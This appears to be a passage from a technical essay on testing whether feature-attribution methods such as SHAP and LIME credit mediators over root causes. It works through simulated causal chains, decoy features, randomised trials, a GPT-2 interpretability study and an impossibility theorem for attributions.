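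For the patient with $R = M = 1$, LIME without bins gives the mediator $M$ 67% of the credit, the same share as marginal SHAP. But its scores are slopes, so for other patients the tester should compare them with the effects of interventions per unit of change in each feature. With the default bins, LIME gives $M$ 74% for the first patient but only 40% for one with $M = 0.9$, so a tester needs many patients to judge it.

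Varying the system as in step 2 changes the results considerably. The next table shows the excess over total effects for a patient with $R = M = 1$, using the best predictor in each system.

| Change to the running example | M's share of total effects | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | +27 | +2 |
| No direct path from R to Y | 50% | +50 | 0 |
| Direct effect of R raised to 1 | 33% | +17 | +4 |
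| Noise in M has variance 0.1 | 40% | +27 | +8 |
| Noise in M has variance 4 | 40% | +27 | −3 |
| Measurement error in M has variance 1 | 40% | −7 | −12 |
| M's noise also raises Y by 0.5 per unit | 40% | +60 | +10 |

The noise in the mediator does not change marginal SHAP here, but it reverses the sign of conditional SHAP's excess. The last row is the earlier example, in which an inherited tendency raises both blood pressure and the risk of stroke.

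The share measure ignores signs, so a method that scores salt at −0.5 would do as well as one that scores it at 0.5. The tester should also count how often a score has the opposite sign from the effect.

It also does not detect the dilution of credit in long chains. In a pure chain where every variable equals 1 for the patient, conditional SHAP gives all the features equal credit. Their total effects are also equal, so the excess is zero however long the chain is. Dividing the root's score by its total effect shows the dilution.

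### Controls

One control is to retrain the model without the mediator. In the running example, the best predictor is then $1.5R$, and salt's score rises from 0.5 to 1.5, its total effect. If a root cause still scores low after retraining, the mediator was not the reason for its low score. The model may have had too little data, or the cause may be weak. This control can mislead if a hidden variable affects both the root cause and the outcome.

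Another control uses chains in which the root cause and the mediator have equal total effects, so any difference in credit comes from their positions. In the systems below, raising either $R$ or $M$ by one unit raises $Y$ by 1, and only the route by which salt affects $Y$ changes. The table shows the mediator's share of the credit, which should be 50% in every system if total effects are the standard.

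| Part of R's effect that passes through M | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP | Causal Shapley | Asymmetric Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Half | 67% | 57% | 50% | 33% |
| All | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The first row is also a test of the code, because salt and blood pressure are unrelated there and any difference from 50% comes from sampling noise or a programming error. In the other rows, marginal SHAP and asymmetric Shapley values make errors of equal size in opposite directions.

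A tester can add decoys, features that have no effect on the outcome, to see whether a method favours nearby causes or anything that predicts well. Flaxman and colleagues used noise columns, proxies that correlate with a real cause, "leaks" computed from the outcome, and noisy copies of a hidden confounder. None of the three methods they compared rejected all of these decoys. In the linear test without confounding, ordinary regression gave proxies an average effect of 0.01 but gave leaks 1.04, while FADO gave both about 0.5.

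The tester should repeat the whole experiment with new random seeds, perhaps 20 or more. Explanations of a thousand patients from one model are not independent tests, because an accident of training affects them all. The interval for the excess should therefore come from the variation between seeds. A single run can be misleading. In Georgiades and Varnava's analysis of an experiment that offered unemployed people a bonus for finding work, the estimated effect of the bonus on one typical person's log unemployment duration was −0.075 in the main run. Over five reruns, the estimate averaged −0.155, with a standard deviation of 0.12.

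Testing many methods and settings also produces some apparent successes by chance, so the tester needs to correct for multiple comparisons. Methods with different names can also produce the same scores. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) reports that four of eight correlations in its linear model remained significant after correction. Three of the four were the same number, because SHAP and two gradient-based methods give identical scores in such a model.

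### Which results would show a preference

The tester should decide in advance how large an excess in the mediator's credit matters, for example 5 percentage points. When credit is compared with total effects, three results together would support the claim that an explainer favours proximate variables. First, the mediator's excess is above 5 points when the method explains the true function. Second, in equal-effect chains, the excess grows as more of the root's effect passes through the mediator. Third, the excess disappears when the root and the mediator are unrelated.

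If the excess appears only in trained models, training causes it. If the excess stays within 5 points in nearly every setting, with intervals narrow enough to rule out a larger one, that counts against a preference. An excess that changes sign when the tester varies the noise or the measurement error also counts against a general preference, because the division of credit then depends more on the data than on the features' positions. If decoys such as thirst gain as much credit as the mediator, correlation is a better explanation than proximity.

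To test whether a method identifies the source of a fault, the tester can put the fault at the root in half of the cases and at the mediator in the other half, then compare two error rates. A method favours proximate variables if it attributes root faults to the mediator more often than it attributes mediator faults to the root. Marginal SHAP does this for the two patients with $M = 3$, because it ranks blood pressure first for both.

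### Tests on real systems

Real interventions avoid the need to invent equations, but most of them identify only some of the effects that the protocol requires.

| Test | What it can identify | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off genes one at a time | Each gene's total effect | Direct effects, and the effects of smaller changes |
| Randomising one treatment | The treatment's total effect | The effects of mediators and personal traits |
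| Randomising a cause and its mediator separately | Both total effects | The direct effect, unless the trial can hold the mediator fixed |
| Injecting a fault | Where the disturbance began | How much each variable matters in normal cases |

Gene experiments come closest to step 4 because a laboratory can switch off upstream or downstream genes and measure the outcome each time. The outcome has to be something that genes affect, such as a cell's growth. Michiels and colleagues' model predicted interferon treatment, which genes don't affect. Michiels and colleagues recommend experiments to confirm the genes their method ranks highest.

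An ordinary randomised trial tests the effect of only one feature. Georgiades and Varnava's data on the bonus experiment also include traits such as age and number of dependents, but nobody randomised these, so the trial cannot show whether they cause longer unemployment. Researchers can still use it to find which traits change the bonus's effect, and these differed from the traits that best predicted how long people stayed unemployed. Having exactly one dependent, for example, ranked 13th for predicting unemployment length and 2nd for changing the bonus's effect.

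To compare the effects of a root cause and its mediator, a hospital would have to randomise both. For example, it could assign some patients to a low-salt diet and, separately, some to a blood pressure drug. If the drug affects strokes only through blood pressure, the trial measures the total effects of both salt and blood pressure on strokes. The hospital could then compare these effects with the explainer's scores for a model trained on earlier patients.

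Flaxman and colleagues added decoy variables to data from a real trial, in which a retailer randomly sent customers a marketing e-mail or nothing and recorded who visited its website. One decoy was a leak, made by adding noise to the outcome. Boosted trees predicted visits almost perfectly from it (AUROC 0.998), and SHAP ranked it first. That ranking described the model correctly but was useless for deciding how to bring in more visitors. FADO is meant to predict the effects of interventions, but it also failed, giving the leak a large effect of 1.03 and the e-mail an effect of −0.01.

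FADO did better on RCT Bench, a public collection of trial data. Over 124 trials without decoys, its estimates correlated with the measured treatment effects at 0.85, compared with 0.96 for CausalPFN, a network designed to estimate such effects. Each trial provides the effect of only one treatment, so the collection can't be used to test how an explainer divides credit between a treatment and its mediators. Physical devices such as the Causal Chambers are more useful for testing this, because an experimenter can set many of their variables directly.

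Software allows even more exact interventions. Xie and Al-Moubayed studied GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They used a network called a sparse autoencoder to break the model's internal activity into thousands of features. They trained classifiers to predict from these features whether a film review was positive, and used SHAP to explain the classifiers. They then changed 116 features one at a time and measured how far each change shifted the language model's output toward "wonderful" or "awful".

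SHAP's scores correlated weakly with the size of these shifts, at 0.26 and 0.28 for two classifiers, and not significantly with their direction. With the nonlinear classifier, SHAP and the two gradient-based methods agreed with one another much more closely, at 0.42 to 0.80. Agreement between explainers is therefore poor evidence that any of them identifies causes correctly. Part of the mismatch may arise because SHAP explained the classifiers, while the interventions measured the language model.

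Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew which change had altered the sentiment. The attribution methods identified the affected features fairly well after an insertion (AUROC 0.79) but hardly better than chance after a deletion (0.52). An explainer could therefore score too well on a test that only adds disturbances.

### A theorem about complete, linear attributions

A method that passes these tests on simple functions may still fail on a neural network. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, which include marginal SHAP and integrated gradients. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

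Suppose someone wants to use a feature's score to decide whether raising that feature slightly would raise or lower the model's output. Sensitivity is the chance of recognising a falling output, and specificity is the chance of recognising a rising one, each taken for the worst model of its kind. The theorem states that any rule based only on the scores satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

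Random guessing does equally well. The same limit applies to distinguishing any other two behaviours near the case, such as the output responding to the feature or not responding at all.

The proof relies on SHAP comparing a case with a whole population. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near the case and any score, some model has both. So a model whose output rises with a feature near the case can give that feature the same score as a model whose output falls. Suppose the part that depends on salt is $0.5R$ in one hospital's model and $-0.5(R - 0.5)^2$ in another's. For a patient with $R = 1$, marginal SHAP gives salt a score of 0.5 in both. But eating slightly more salt raises the first model's output and lowers the second's, with slopes of 0.5 and −0.5.

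The theorem applies only if some of the baseline data lie outside the neighbourhood of the case and the class of models is flexible enough to behave differently inside the neighbourhood than outside it. Neural networks are flexible enough, but linear models are not. The theorem doesn't cover LIME, because LIME is not complete. Conditional SHAP violates the linearity requirement when features are correlated. In the running example, linearity would require a score of 0.5 for salt, but conditional SHAP gives 0.875.

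A worst-case result doesn't show how often explainers fail on real models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then used the explainers' scores to decide whether to raise or lower a feature and to detect whether the model responds to it. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. LIME and simple gradients did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no method did well on images.

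These results concern how a model responds to its inputs. That is a separate problem from an explainer shifting credit from root causes to mediators, though both can occur together. Because of these results, the tester should include the type of model that people will use in practice, since success on the linear example is weak evidence about a network.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then running the model on many altered inputs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a model responds to small changes in ten features, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, provided the model's output cannot change too abruptly. Someone who needs only the model's response can therefore measure it without SHAP. Measuring how changing a feature would affect a patient still requires an experiment or a causal model.

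### The gap between simulated and real graphs

An explainer's test results also depend on the simulated systems. In Flaxman and colleagues' linear systems with non-normal noise, the correlation between SHAP and the true effects fell from 0.51 with 5 features to 0.34 with 13. FADO's correlations, often above 0.9, come from the same families of systems it was trained on, so it may do worse on data from other families.

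Some tests use real features and simulate only the outcome. Flaxman and colleagues did this with 58 features from a real study, sampling eight at a time. This keeps the correlations between features realistic, but nobody knows how the features affect one another. Researchers can therefore use such data to check whether a method finds the direct causes in the outcome equation, but not to calculate the total effect of a root cause that acts through another feature.

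Michiels and colleagues found that a hidden confounder their method didn't model distorted the sizes of its scores for the affected features. Their main benchmark had no such confounders and gave the method the true causal graph, so the method would probably do worse on real data. Before relying on a simulation, a tester can compare it with the real data on properties such as correlation strength, noise level and the accuracy of a trained model. Even a perfect match wouldn't confirm the graph, because graphs with opposite arrows can produce the same data.

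### Is a causal model the right standard?

The protocol treats a causal model as the standard for a correct explanation. *Position* defends this view for explainable AI in general. It reduces the field's questions to six, ranging from what generated the data to why a decision would have differed. Under its two theorems, someone with the true structural causal model can answer all six if there are no hidden common causes, while any other model will lead to at least one wrong answer.

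The second theorem follows almost directly from its premises, because the paper defines a correct answer as one that matches the true model and assumes that any two different models disagree on at least one of the six questions. The theorem doesn't identify which answer will be wrong. A hospital that wants only salt's total effect could learn it from a randomised trial without knowing any of the equations. Flaxman and colleagues make the related point that observational data may fit several causal models that differ in structure but imply the same effect for every feature.

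*Position* treats the true model as an ideal for practical methods to approximate, much as statisticians compare classifiers with the best possible one. It acknowledges that finding causal models is about as hard as the problem it would solve, and that explanations based on correlation may be enough to spot patterns or biases.

Janzing and colleagues argue that an attribution should describe only the software. Their view partly overlaps with *Position*, because a program is also a causal system in which inputs produce outputs, and *Position* counts questions about a program's workings among the six. Both agree that an explanation should match the effects of interventions, but they differ on whether the intervention changes a number in a patient's record or the patient's diet.

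*Position* itself discusses a deeper objection, that people may not think in structural equations. They reason about objects and forces, and ask what would have happened if an object had not been there or a reasonable person had acted differently. These questions are hard to express as setting one variable to a value. An explanation could match the effects of every intervention and still not give people what they want.

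Even a complete causal model doesn't determine which quantity to use as the yardstick. In the simplest version of the bank example from *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, the bank rejects every woman without a credit check and every man with bad credit. Alice has bad credit. If only her gender were different, the bank would check her credit and reject her. If only her credit were different, the bank would still reject her because she is a woman. Both total effects are zero, so the yardstick's shares are undefined. The paper instead holds fixed that Alice never failed a credit check. Under that condition, a man would have received the loan, so her gender was the cause. The two calculations use the same causal model and differ only in which facts the analyst holds fixed.
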